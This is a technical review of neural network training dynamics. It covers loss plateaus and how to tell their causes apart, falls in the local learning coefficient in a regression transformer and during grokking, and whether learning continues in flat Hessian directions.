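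What grows fastest depends on the architecture. In a linear network, the strongest remaining pattern grows first, across all the units together. In a simplified attention layer without the softmax, one head gets ahead of the others because it started slightly larger. A simple model of this growth is dv/dt = v², where v is the size of a head. If two heads start at 0.01 and 0.008, the first reaches 1 after 99 time units, when the second is still at about 0.038, so the first has gone from 25% larger to 26 times as large.

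This difference leads to predictions that Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations. Adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus because it brought the starting sizes closer together, but widening a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear network but only shortened them in the attention model. Larger random starting weights shortened the plateaus in both.

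The explanation of why units join one at a time covers only two-layer linear and quadratic networks, and part of it is heuristic. For ReLU and deeper networks, the evidence that training follows these paths comes mostly from simulations. Networks with tanh units probably don't behave this way in general. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether their list of zero-gradient points is complete. If it were, every plateau at such a point would mean the network was computing something a narrower network could compute.

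A network on a saddle plateau has spare units, and many changes to their weights don't affect the loss, but at least one change lowers it. In *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025) give a way to check for such a change in networks with one hidden layer and squared error. In a network with a single output, what they call an *escape neuron* has an outgoing weight of zero, but its incoming weights can turn in some direction that makes its activity correlate with the network's remaining errors. If the incoming weights turn by a small amount t in that direction and the outgoing weight grows to size t with the right sign, the loss falls in proportion to t².

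Wu and colleagues prove that a point where training stalls is a local minimum if it has no escape neurons. For networks with a single output, the reverse is also true. A ReLU unit that is firmly off for every training example can't be an escape neuron, because it stays off when its weights change slightly. If all the spare units are like this, their weights are slack and won't help training leave the plateau.

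### Redundant units

Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, found a plateau that has real slack but still ends in a sudden drop. They start with the best network with H − 1 hidden units and split one unit into two copies with the same incoming weights. If the original outgoing weight was v, the copies get λv and (1 − λ)v. Varying λ moves the weights along a line where the network's function stays the same and the gradient is zero everywhere.

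In some cases, the points on the line with λ between 0 and 1 are local minima and the points outside this segment are saddles, or the other way round. In other cases, the whole line consists of saddles. If there are local minima and training updates the weights after each example, the weights move towards the minima and then wander along them at random. The loss falls only when the weights reach the saddles. A random walk takes on average about four times as long to cover twice the distance, so reaching the saddles can take a very long time.

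Fukumizu and Amari tested this with a network of two inputs, three hidden units and 100 training examples. They started it close to a stable segment, and the error stayed on a plateau for about 50,000 passes through the data before dropping steeply. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) later reviewed how such singular regions slow learning in small models.

This particular plateau is probably not common in practice. Fukumizu and Amari's simulation used no bias terms and started near the segment. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues ran a larger set of small networks without biases in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025), and found that 10% to 30% of runs ended on stable segments. Almost none did when the hidden units had biases. Zhang and colleagues report that the saddles their networks visited involved zero, proportional or linearly dependent weights, rather than this line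 of exact copies.

### Channels that run off to infinity

Martinelli and colleagues found a more common trap, which they call a *channel to infinity*, that runs roughly parallel to these lines of saddles. In these channels, two hidden units have nearly the same incoming weights and large outgoing weights of opposite sign, so most of their output cancels. As training continues, the two units' incoming weights get closer together and their outgoing weights grow without limit.

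The cancellation leaves something useful behind. If the units' activation function is σ and their inputs are z + ε and z − ε, outgoing weights of 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε) give

(σ(z + ε) − σ(z − ε)) / 2ε,

which approaches the slope of σ at z as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.1 the outgoing weights are 5 and −5, and with ε = 0.01 they are 50 and −50. The pair can therefore approximate a function that neither unit could compute alone, and the exact version lies at infinitely large weights.

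The remaining loss along the channel is proportional to ε², and ε is proportional to 1/D, where D is the difference between the outgoing weights. The remaining loss therefore falls as 1/D² and the slope as 1/D³. If the weights follow this slope, D grows as the fourth root of the training time, so making D ten times larger takes about 10,000 times as much training time. Martinelli and colleagues never saw their solver stop in a channel, but they had to alternate ordinary training with jumps to smaller ε to get far along one.

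The channel is an endless slack direction for any tolerance larger than the remaining loss. It is unusual because training always pushes the weights the same way along it. The sharpness also rises as the weights move outwards, because the large outgoing weights amplify any error in the incoming ones. In a toy example with two hidden units, SGD and Adam easily found the channel's entrance but soon got stuck at what looked like an ordinary flat minimum.

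Small networks trained on regression tasks often reached such channels, and did so more often when the target function was rough. The channels appeared with several smooth activation functions and in every hidden layer of the deeper networks tested. Martinelli and colleagues expected large models to have them but had not measured how often they occur. It is unclear whether ReLU networks have them.

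### Progress along a valley floor

The plateaus described so far occur because the weights move slowly. A high learning rate can also cause a plateau while the weights are moving quickly, because they bounce between the walls of a valley and the loss stays well above its value at the valley floor.

Suppose the loss across the valley is hx²/2 and the gradient noise in that direction has standard deviation σ. At a small learning rate η, the weights bounce between the valley walls, which adds about ησ²/4 to the average loss. With σ = 2, a rate of 0.2 adds about 0.2 and a rate of 0.02 adds about 0.02. The higher rate also moves the weights ten times as fast along a gentle slope in the valley floor. If the floor drops by 0.01 while the measured loss fluctuates by 0.05 from batch to batch, the loss curve will look flat.

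Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, use this picture to explain a common way of training language models, in which the learning rate stays high for most of the run and then falls quickly near the end. The loss improves slowly while the rate is high and drops sharply when the rate falls. They conjecture that the pretraining loss is shaped like a valley with a river at the bottom, and that the weights move downstream throughout the run but settle near the river only when the rate falls.

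Some of their evidence comes from measuring the loss along the straight line between two checkpoints. When both checkpoints came from the high-learning-rate phase, the loss was lower in the middle of the line than at either end, as expected if both were on the hillsides of a river valley. The loss fell smoothly from the earlier checkpoint to the later one when both came from the final phase. These results fit a river valley well, although one line can't show much of the loss surface's shape in a space with hundreds of millions of dimensions.

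In this picture, the river follows the direction of lowest curvature, and most long-run progress comes from moving along it. So the loss can still depend on a direction with a near-zero eigenvalue if the slope along that direction is small but persistent.

However, a drop in loss after lowering the learning rate doesn't show that the weights had been making progress, because less bouncing lowers the loss even in a valley with a level floor. To test for progress, one can lower the rate in the same way from an early and a late checkpoint on the plateau and compare the final losses. In the example above, the loss would drop by about 0.2 from each checkpoint, but the later one would finish 0.01 lower.

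### When rounding removes the gradient

A plateau in cross-entropy loss can also come from rounding. Let m be the margin by which the right answer's score leads all the wrong answers combined. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and standard software computes it by adding e^(−m) to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed loss is then zero, and so is the gradient on the right answer's score. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, put the limit at about 5.5 for the 16-bit format bfloat16 and 36.7 for 64-bit arithmetic.

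Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, a study of *grokking*, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They trained small networks without weight decay to add two numbers and find the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Once a network had fitted every training example, most of the gradient pointed towards scaling up all its scores. The margins grew until rounding errors affected the softmax, and test accuracy then stopped improving. The stall came later when the softmax used 64-bit arithmetic. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, the networks generalised without weight decay.

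Very little training loss remained at that point, so the fitted examples had already created slack by any practical tolerance. But the tiny gradient still contained information about how to improve the network. Rounding destroys this information, which Adam could otherwise use because it divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size.

It doesn't stop the weights entirely, because the gradients on the wrong answers' scores remain. Barron and colleagues describe how this can turn a plateau into a series of spikes. While every example is past the limit, Adam's running average shrinks. When a few examples slip back below it, their gradients return, Adam divides them by a very small number, and the weights take a huge step. On one task without weight decay, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With a corrected formula, the same kind of network reached 85%. *Grokking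 or Glitching?* (2026) found that computing only the scores and the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes.

A run can reach a second plateau after the first is removed. With the corrected formula and weight decay, the margin in one modular-addition task still stopped growing at about 18, because Adam adds a small constant to its divisor. Once the gradients are smaller than this constant, Adam's steps shrink and weight decay can balance them. Higher precision would not make the margin grow again in this kind of run. Barron and colleagues predicted a margin of about 18.4 for the usual constant of 10⁻⁸. For 10⁻¹², they predicted 27.6 and measured 27.4. They say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

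### Telling the plateaus apart

On a true late plateau, the loss has settled while the weights drift along slack directions, as in the earlier two-weight example with noisy labels. The label noise contributed 0.125 to the average halved loss throughout the 40,000 steps. The bouncing added another 0.005 at the start and 0.0025 at the end, so the curve would have looked nearly flat. Gradually lowering the learning rate to zero from either the first or the last step stops the bouncing, and the product of the two weights settles at 1. The two runs end at the same loss with different weights, which is the result to look for in a larger network.

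The table lists the expected results of four tests. Most entries are inferred from the mechanisms rather than from experiments that compared the plateaus side by side.

| Cause of the plateau | Perturb the weights, then retrain | Lower the learning rate | Raise the precision | Train longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle | Loss can drop sooner | Escape takes more steps | No change | Sudden drop |
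| Stable segment of redundant units | Small push returns to the segment, large one may escape | Random walk slows | No change | Sudden drop after an unpredictable wait |
| Channel to infinity | Small push returns to the channel | Movement slows | Little change | Loss creeps down as outgoing weights grow |
| Sloping valley floor | Returns to the valley | Immediate drop, lower final loss from later checkpoints | No change | Slow fall |
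| Rounding in the softmax | Lost gradients may return, perhaps with a spike | Lost gradients stay at zero | Lost gradients return | Stall or repeated spikes |
| Settled loss with drifting weights | Same loss at different weights | Similar final loss from early and late checkpoints | No change | Same loss, weights keep moving |

Rounding is the easiest cause of a plateau to check for, because the check only requires recomputing the loss of a saved checkpoint in 64-bit arithmetic. If many examples have a loss of exactly zero in the original format but a positive loss in 64-bit, rounding is at least part of the cause.

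Perturbing the weights works best in a chosen direction. In the weak pattern above, raising the product of the two weights from 0.001 to 0.1 cuts the time to half-learning from 3.5 units to 1.1. That requires moving both weights together, and a random perturbation of a network with millions of weights moves them very little in any given direction. The eigenvector for the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue is a better direction to try. Slightly negative eigenvalues are common in trained networks, so finding one is weaker evidence of slack than reaching a clearly lower loss by training from the new point.

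A small perturbation can also make a trap look like a settled minimum, because the network may return to it. When Martinelli and colleagues perturbed networks at different points along a line of duplicated units, those on the stable segment returned to it, while the others left the line and reached other minima. If two units have become copies, one can therefore shift outgoing weight from one to the other until the network is outside the stable segment, then perturb it slightly and resume training. Shifting the weight doesn't change the function, so any later fall in the loss shows that the plateau was a trap. A sign of a channel is a pair of units whose incoming weights are converging while their outgoing weights grow in opposite directions.

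Training longer can show that a plateau was temporary, but it can't confirm that the loss has settled. Fukumizu and Amari's network, for example, would have looked finished at 40,000 passes. If the loss stays flat, comparing low-learning-rate runs from early and late checkpoints gives better evidence than more training, because it also shows whether noise is hiding progress toward lower loss. The comparison can still miss a network that is wandering along a stable segment, so the check for duplicated units is needed as well.

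## Where has complexity been seen to fall during training?

The clearest case is a small transformer that learned to do linear regression. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) at many points in its training. The estimate rose for the first 40,000 steps and then fell over the next 280,000, while the loss kept improving slightly.

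### A transformer that learns regression

Each training example is a short sequence of inputs and labels. A vector t of four random numbers defines the task. Each input x is another random vector with four entries, and its label is t·x plus noise with a variance of 0.125. The network receives up to eight inputs and has to predict each label from the pairs before it. Because t changes with every sequence, the network has to infer it from the sequence rather than store it in its weights. This is called *in-context learning*.

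The network had 51,717 weights and two layers with four attention heads each. Hoogland and colleagues trained it with Adam for 500,000 steps on 256 new sequences per step, without weight decay or dropout. They smoothed the curve of LLC estimates and divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off.

| Steps | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the network |
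|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about zero for every label |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to infer the task from the sequence |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Many weights near the output went to zero |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse continued and spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

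The two falls add up to 56.4, about a third of the estimate's earlier rise. An ordinary curved direction contributes 1/2, so this is equivalent to losing about 113 of them. Over the same steps, the loss fell by 0.12, less than 5% of its total improvement. The loss was nearly flat, so this period is close to the late phase as defined earlier.

Repeated estimates of the LLC had a standard deviation of about 4.2, averaged over training. The larger fall is about ten times that, and the smaller one about three times. Hoogland and colleagues trained the network five times with different starting weights and batch orders, and every run went through the same five stages. They report very little variation between runs, though somewhat more towards the end of training. They give the exact changes for only one run, so the standard deviation of the fall across runs can't be calculated from their reported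 results.

### Normalisation weights that go to zero

Layer normalisation, applied just before the output, rescales the network's 64 activations to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, then multiplies each by its own weight and adds a bias. A final set of weights, the *unembedding*, combines the 64 results into a prediction. During the two stages in which the LLC fell, a large share of the normalisation and unembedding weights went to zero, so the prediction ended up depending on only a handful of the 64 dimensions.

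One dimension contributes v(gz + c) to the prediction, where z is the normalised activation, g is its normalisation weight, c is the bias and v is the unembedding weight. If g is zero, the contribution is the constant vc, so v and c affect the prediction only through their product. If c is zero as well, v can take any value without changing the prediction.

The collapsed pair g and v can't account for much of the fall by itself, though. With c at zero, the pair is the two-weight model with target 0, whose crossing has the same LLC of 1/2 as an ordinary point on the curve. More of the fall probably comes from earlier weights that lose their influence when the pairs they feed into collapse. In this network, the last feed-forward layer writes to each of the 64 dimensions through 64 weights. Once a dimension's pair collapses, those 64 weights affect the prediction only slightly, through the average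 and variance used in the normalisation. If 40 dimensions collapse, 2,560 weights lose most of their influence this way.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the fall in the LLC. Strictly, their argument holds only if the weights reach exactly zero, and they don't know how small a weight must be to count as zero in practice. The collapse later spread to other normalisation layers, most clearly the one before the first attention block. In some of the layers in between, the weights shrank but didn't get very close to zero.

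They found two other candidates. The embedding turns five numbers per token into 64 activations, and one of its five components fell from about 3% of the activations' variance to about 1.5%. This began near the end of the second stage, when the LLC was still rising but more slowly. Several attention heads also came to attend to fixed positions, such as the previous input, regardless of what the sequence contained. If a head never attends to some position, the weights that would carry information from that position stop affecting the loss, but it isn't clear whether any head ignored a position completely.

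While the weights collapsed, the network kept improving on typical sequences and on unusually large task vectors t, but it got worse on sequences whose inputs had more than about three times the usual variance. So the LLC on the training distribution can fall while performance on other inputs gets worse. The experiment doesn't establish whether the collapse caused the worse performance.

### What drove the fall?

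Since the run had no weight decay, something else shrank the weights. One possible cause is the learning rate, which rose steadily to a peak of 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell. The smaller fall in the LLC happened entirely while the rate was rising, and the larger one began before the peak and ended after it. The LLC stopped falling once the rate had dropped considerably.

This timing fits the noise effects described earlier, which get stronger as the learning rate rises. The regression labels also contain noise that training can't remove. But the theories behind those effects mostly describe plain SGD, and this network used Adam. Separating the effect of the schedule from that of longer training would require a comparison run at a constant learning rate.

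A high learning rate could also distort the estimate. The estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss as its baseline, and Cai found that this choice can reverse a late trend. With these settings, the estimator multiplies the samples' average excess loss by 66.7, so the fall of 44.1 means that the excess loss fell by 0.66. The test loss improved by only 0.08 from step 126,000 to the end of training. If the checkpoint at step 126,000 was that far above the valley floor, its estimate was off by about 5. An error in the baseline therefore probably can't explain the fall of 44.1, though it could easily produce the rise of 3.56 at the end.

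The same arithmetic makes the estimate harder to interpret as an exponent at a minimum. The rise of 170.4 during the first two stages corresponds to an excess loss of about 2.6, and all of training lowered the loss by only 2.7. The typical network sampled near the peak had therefore lost most of what it had learned. By the earlier formula for a quadratic direction, a direction with curvature of about 0.1 counts for half its full value at these settings. Many directions may have dropped below that curvature without becoming flat. The fall is better described as a drop in the network's sensitivity to fairly large random changes in its weights.

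The Hessian's largest eigenvalue and the sum of its eigenvalues fell with the LLC at first, but both began rising around step 120,000 while the LLC kept falling. The steepest directions seem to have become steeper as others lost their influence. A general flattening of the landscape would have lowered all three measures.

Hoogland and colleagues call their results suggestive evidence that degeneracy is linked to the network's development, and say a causal link remains to be established. They also say that current theories of how networks develop don't account for stages in which the LLC falls. Saddle-to-saddle theory describes networks that become more complex as they learn. The free energy formula doesn't explain why the network reached a less degenerate solution before simplifying. The formula favours a lower LLC at equal loss, so an ideal Bayesian learner wouldn't be expected to settle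 at that solution first.

### A smaller dip in a language model

The same paper tracked a language model with 3.4 million weights and two layers of attention heads. The model trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens, with weight decay and a constant learning rate. The LLC estimate rose by 48.9 over the first 6,500 steps, as the model learned which tokens tend to follow each other. It then fell by 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and rose by 10.4 over the rest of training.

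During the dip, two heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token. These heads later formed half of an *induction circuit*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The other half formed mainly after step 8,500, while the LLC was rising again. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the dip may come from interactions between heads, but they didn't identify a mechanism.

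This dip is much weaker evidence of lost complexity. The multiplier was 21.7, so the dip corresponds to a change of 0.07 in excess loss, while the loss fell by 0.18 over the same 2,000 steps. A modest change in the checkpoint's height above the nearest low point would be enough to produce the dip. Random noise is an unlikely cause, because all five training seeds went through this stage and a one-layer model had a similar dip between steps 400 and 900. But a bias in the estimator could recur in every run. The dip also came while the model was still learning quickly, so it isn't an example of weight directions that stop affecting the loss late in training.

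### Memorising first, then cleaning up

Late simplification is easier to see in grokking, because the network fits its training data long before it generalises. The usual task is again addition modulo a fixed number p, and the network trains on only some of the possible pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. With p = 113, their network represented each number as an angle at a few different frequencies and combined the angles to add the numbers. A candidate answer c for the sum a + b then gets a score built from terms of the form

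cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The correct c makes the term for every frequency k equal to 1, while a wrong c makes the terms vary with k, so its total score is lower.

In their main run, the network memorised the training pairs in about 1,400 steps. The circuit for addition then grew until around step 9,400, while test performance remained poor. Over the next 4,600 steps, the network lost most of its memorised solution, and test accuracy jumped only during this period. The three periods are usually called *memorisation*, *circuit formation* and *cleanup*. The sudden improvement therefore came from a gradual process that took thousands of steps.

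A simple model shows how weight decay can do this without changing the training loss. Suppose a general circuit supplies a share s of the correct output and memorisation supplies the remaining 1 − s. Both are made of pairs of weights that multiply each other. The smallest sum of squares that gives a product t is 2t, with both weights equal to √t. If the circuit needs 10 pairs with product s, and memorisation needs 100 pairs with product 1 − s, the total is

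2(10s + 100(1 − s)) = 200 − 180s.

The total is 200 when the network only memorises, 110 when memorisation and the circuit each produce half the output, and 20 when the circuit produces all of it. Weight decay therefore pushes s to 1. The training output is correct at every value of s, so s is a slack direction for the training loss. The test loss does depend on s, because the memorised part doesn't help on a new pair.

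### The LLC before, during and after grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) measured the LLC through this process in two-layer networks that square the input to each hidden unit. The main experiment used p = 53, a width of 1,024 and 100 random seeds.

On average, the LLC rose to a peak after the network had fitted its training data, then fell as accuracy on new pairs climbed. It kept falling after accuracy on both the training data and new pairs had reached its maximum, and eventually levelled off. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues peaked and fell at about the same time as the LLC, but began to rise once accuracy had stopped improving. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from the training data alone, so that data was enough to detect a change that didn't show up in training accuracy.

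The networks were trained with squared error, so saturation of a cross-entropy loss can't explain this fall. The late split between the LLC and the eigenvalue sum is much like the one in the regression transformer. Cullen and colleagues explain it as weight decay removing parts the network doesn't need while the remaining directions get sharper.

But weight decay may have been too weak to do that in this experiment, where the coefficient was 0.00001 and the learning rate was 0.0001. If the optimiser applied the decay as a separate shrinkage, as in the earlier examples, an unused weight would take a billion steps to shrink by a factor of e. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the same shrinkage took only about 1,000 steps. Unless Cullen and colleagues applied the decay in another way, gradient noise or the ordinary training gradient probably contributed more than weight decay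 did.

Their theory is less convincing than their measurements. They derive an LLC for a memorising solution in which the first layer stays frozen, and another for a generalising solution that uses every hidden unit. With p = 53 and a width K of 1,024, the formulas give:

| Solution | Formula | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower limit | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper limit | pK/2 | 27,136 |
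| Generalising, all units distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

These values would make the LLC rise during grokking, not fall, though the comparison isn't fair because the memorising figures count only the second layer's weights. Cullen and colleagues allow for a lower final value if the network uses fewer distinct units, but it would have to use 343 or fewer to get below the upper limit for memorisation. They also found that the final LLC grew in proportion to width, which they take as a sign that wider networks don't simply repeat a small solution and leave the other units idle. So the formulas, as they stand, don't explain the measured fall.

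Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from one basin to another. An LLC curve alone can't confirm this, because the estimate would also fall if the weights moved continuously along a single connected set of low-loss solutions, as in the model with the share s. Testing for a barrier between basins would require measuring the loss along paths between checkpoints from before and after the transition.

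Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, asked whether the LLC could help predict when a network will grok. He hypothesized that the logarithm of the waiting time depends on the change in free energy, much as the logarithm of a chemical reaction's rate depends on an energy barrier. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the pairs, and estimated the LLC before and after the transition for the 168 that grokked.

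The data fit a line poorly, though its slope was consistent. The slope is hard to interpret because the paper defines the change in free energy with the opposite sign to the one it then assumes. More fundamentally, a reaction's speed depends on the height of the barrier, but these estimates compare only the two sides of it, a problem Lakkapragada partly acknowledges. The 332 networks that never grokked would have been a useful comparison, since their LLC might also have fallen with more training.

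Lakkapragada's second test used 60 very small networks that learn to store several features in a few dimensions. The slope had the opposite sign in this test, but the sign changed when he detected the transitions differently, so he called the result inconclusive.

In one of his side experiments, on fitting sine waves, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise had a lower LLC than a simple model built from the right waves. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't contradict a fall in LLC within one network. But it does mean that a lower LLC doesn't reliably identify the solution that generalises when the architectures differ.

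### Weight decay and slingshots

Grokking doesn't always need weight decay, even though weight decay easily explains cleanup. Prieto and colleagues got networks to generalise without it by replacing the exponential in the softmax, and the regression transformer lost many of its weights without it too. So weight decay is only one cause of late simplification, though probably the main one where it is strong, as in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied.

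Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) described another route in *The Slingshot Mechanism*. They trained networks for a long time with Adam and similar optimisers, without weight decay. Training alternated between calm periods and sudden instability, when the training loss spiked and the last layer's weights grew quickly. They called these events *slingshots*, and in their runs grokking almost always happened at the start of one.

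A slingshot might help by moving the weights out of a region where training had stalled. But at least some of these spikes probably come from the rounding errors described in the previous section, and such spikes can also damage a network. Slingshots also seem unnecessary for generalisation, since networks trained with a modified softmax generalised without them. They seem more like a side effect of the optimiser that sometimes restarts stalled training.

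This rounding account also can't explain the fall that Cullen and colleagues measured, because they used squared error, which has no softmax whose gradients can round to zero.

### Dead directions under different optimisers

Looking for weights near zero can reveal what training has removed from the regression transformer's normalisation layers, because each normalisation weight belongs to a single dimension. In other layers, whether this works depends on the optimiser. Shirodkar reports that standard optimisers can leave a shallow network's dead direction spread across many weights, so no single weight looks dead. In one transformer block with GELU units, the true order of such a direction was 2. A scan along the direction gave 1.95, while a scan along one of the original weight axes gave 1.26.

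In deeper networks, a standard optimiser can leave the dead structure too diffuse to assign an order. Shirodkar found cleaner dead directions with an optimiser that *orthogonalises* its updates, meaning it makes each update to a weight matrix equally strong in all the directions it affects. But orthogonalising doesn't reliably produce clean dead directions. Muon also orthogonalises its updates, and the deep transformer trained with it had no dead direction clean enough to measure.

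The number of near-zero weights can therefore differ between two networks that have lost about the same amount of complexity. The sampled LLC has an advantage here, because rotating a dead direction in weight space doesn't change the volume of low-loss weights around it. But the LLC is only a total, so it can't be used to identify which part of the network has simplified. The two methods would be most useful together on the same checkpoints during grokking. Even that comparison would have gaps, because the sampler failed on some of Shirodkar's modular-addition checkpoints.

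### Earlier reports of falling Fisher information

The idea that networks simplify late in training is older than these LLC studies. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tracked the Fisher information of image classifiers, summed over all the weights, to measure how strongly the predictions respond to changes in the weights. The sum rose quickly early in training and then fell. Temporarily blurring the training images did the most lasting damage early in training, around when the Fisher information was high. They described the later decline as a phase in which the network reorganises and discards information it doesn't need.

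The decline in Fisher information may simply reflect the network fitting its training examples well. For a two-class network, each example's Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the score, the same product that shrinks in the cross-entropy Hessian as p approaches 1. A good fit is therefore enough to lower it, even if no weight loses its influence on the output. This objection doesn't apply to the early rise or to the finding about when blurring does damage.

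Fisher information can also rise and fall around a specific event. Hoogland and colleagues note that Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) found such a spike in masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, when attention heads began to follow the grammar of the sentence. A temporary spike is different from a general decline over the rest of training.

### Is there a general compression phase?

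In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) proposed that training has a short phase in which the network fits its labels and a much longer one in which it compresses its inputs. They measured compression using the mutual information between the input and a hidden layer, which is the number of bits of information about the input that the layer's activations contain. In their small tanh networks, the mutual information rose and then fell. They attributed the fall to gradient noise and thought this compression helped the networks generalise.

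Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They found that the compression came mostly from the shape of tanh. Both groups estimated the information by sorting the activations into bins, and large weights push most tanh outputs into the bins near −1 and 1.

For example, four equally likely inputs might give a tanh unit pre-activations of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Its outputs are then about −0.96, −0.76, 0.76 and 0.96, which fall into four different bins of width 0.1 and so carry 2 bits of information. If the weights triple, the outputs are all within 0.01 of −1 or 1, so they fill only two bins and carry 1 bit. A ReLU unit would output 0, 0, 1 and 2 before this growth and 0, 0, 3 and 6 after it, which is 1.5 bits both times.

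Saxe and colleagues found no general compression phase in their ReLU and linear networks, and some of these still generalised well. Compression also appeared in networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, so it didn't require gradient noise. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) raised the more fundamental objection that, in a network without randomness, the exact mutual information between a continuous input and the activations is usually infinite, or else doesn't depend on the weights. The binned estimate instead measures how tightly the activations cluster. Goldfeld's team observed such clustering during training, and it can be a real change in the network, but it isn't strictly a loss of information.

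This dispute is about activations, while the LLC is about weights. Activation compression and a falling LLC can occur together, since a saturated tanh unit responds weakly to changes in its incoming weights, but neither implies the other in general. The failure to find a universal compression phase is therefore not evidence against the LLC's fall in the regression transformer, but it is a reason not to assume from this one case that other networks will go through the same stage.

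### How much has been repeated?

The fall in complexity during grokking has the most support. Cullen and colleagues ran their main experiment with 100 seeds and repeated it with other values of p, other widths and other training settings. They also cite similar results from a 2023 project by Panickssery and Vaintrob. But all of this evidence comes from modular addition and depends on one kind of sampling estimator.

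| Reported change | Training runs | How it was measured | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC falls in the regression transformer | 5, exact changes for 1 | Sampling | Large disturbances, changing learning rate |
| Its normalisation weights collapse | 1 in detail | Directly from the weights | Cause unknown |
| LLC dips in the small language model | 5, exact changes for 1 | Sampling | Small enough to be a baseline error |
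| LLC falls during grokking | 100 in the main experiment | Sampling | Mostly modular addition |
| Free energy is related to grokking time | 168 | Sampling | Poor fit, no networks that failed to grok |

Hoogland et al. and Cullen et al. worked on different tasks, and both found that the LLC fell late in training while the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues rose. In the networks that Saghir et al. trained on image data, the LLC levelled off while the sum kept falling. These results make it fairly clear that curvature can't substitute for the LLC, but they don't establish how either usually changes late in training.

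Lakkapragada's tests on simpler models show that the estimator can give LLC values that are too low. For products of two matrices with a known LLC, the estimates followed the right curve but were typically more than 10% too low. For polynomials, they fell well below the value expected from the number of coefficients. A likely reason is that high powers hardly affect the loss. If x is never larger than 0.5, x⁵⁰ is never larger than about 10⁻¹⁵, so its coefficient can vary almost freely during sampling. Lakkapragada instead suggests that restricting the inputs to an interval lets different polynomials compute the same function, but two polynomials that agree on a whole interval are identical.

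An estimation error could create a false trend only if it changes during training, for example with the slope or the noise. In Cai's small MNIST networks, correcting for batch noise turned a late fall in one estimate into a late rise. None of the studies that found a falling LLC in transformers or during grokking applied that correction. The regression transformer would be a good model to try it on first, because its collapsed weights provide a separate check.

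## Does learning stop in the flat directions?

When the loss has almost no curvature along a weight direction, learning has not necessarily stopped along that direction. An older paper seemed to suggest that it had. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) found that soon after training starts, nearly all of the gradient lies in a handful of directions with the highest curvature.

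For a classifier with k classes, the *dominant subspace* is the space spanned by the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The *bulk subspace* is everything perpendicular to it. With ten classes, the dominant subspace has ten dimensions, however many weights the network has. In fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the share of the gradient's squared length that lay in the dominant subspace started small and quickly rose close to 1. The subspace itself changed little after about the first 100 steps.

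To first order, a gradient step with learning rate η lowers the loss by η times the squared length of the gradient. If the dominant part of the gradient has nearly all of that squared length, a step using only that part should work almost as well as a full one. Gur-Ari and colleagues therefore suggested that learning may happen in a tiny subspace, provided the first-order approximation holds. This is exactly right in the simple model they solved, a linear classifier for two classes with all the examples of each class at a single point. In that model, the bulk has zero curvature and zero gradient.

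### Removing one part of each update

*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) tested the idea on three small networks, using squared error and batches of 50 examples.

| Network | Training data | Dominant dimensions | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer fully connected, width 200 | 5,000 MNIST digits | 10 | 0.01 |
| 3-layer convolutional, width 32 | 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.001 |
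| 2-layer transformer, width 64 | 1,000 sentences from SST-2, labelled by sentiment | 2 | 0.001 |

Each network trained with ordinary SGD until the running average of the dominant part's length exceeded 95% of the gradient's length. Training then continued in three ways: with the full update, only its dominant part, and only its bulk part. At the 95% threshold, the bulk part has about 31% of the gradient's length and less than 10% of its squared length.

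In the dominant-only runs, the loss stopped falling and, over a long run, slowly rose. The bulk-only runs lowered the loss about as well as full SGD, although they discarded most of each update. Dominant-only training also failed with cross-entropy loss, on two standard image architectures, and with momentum and Adam.

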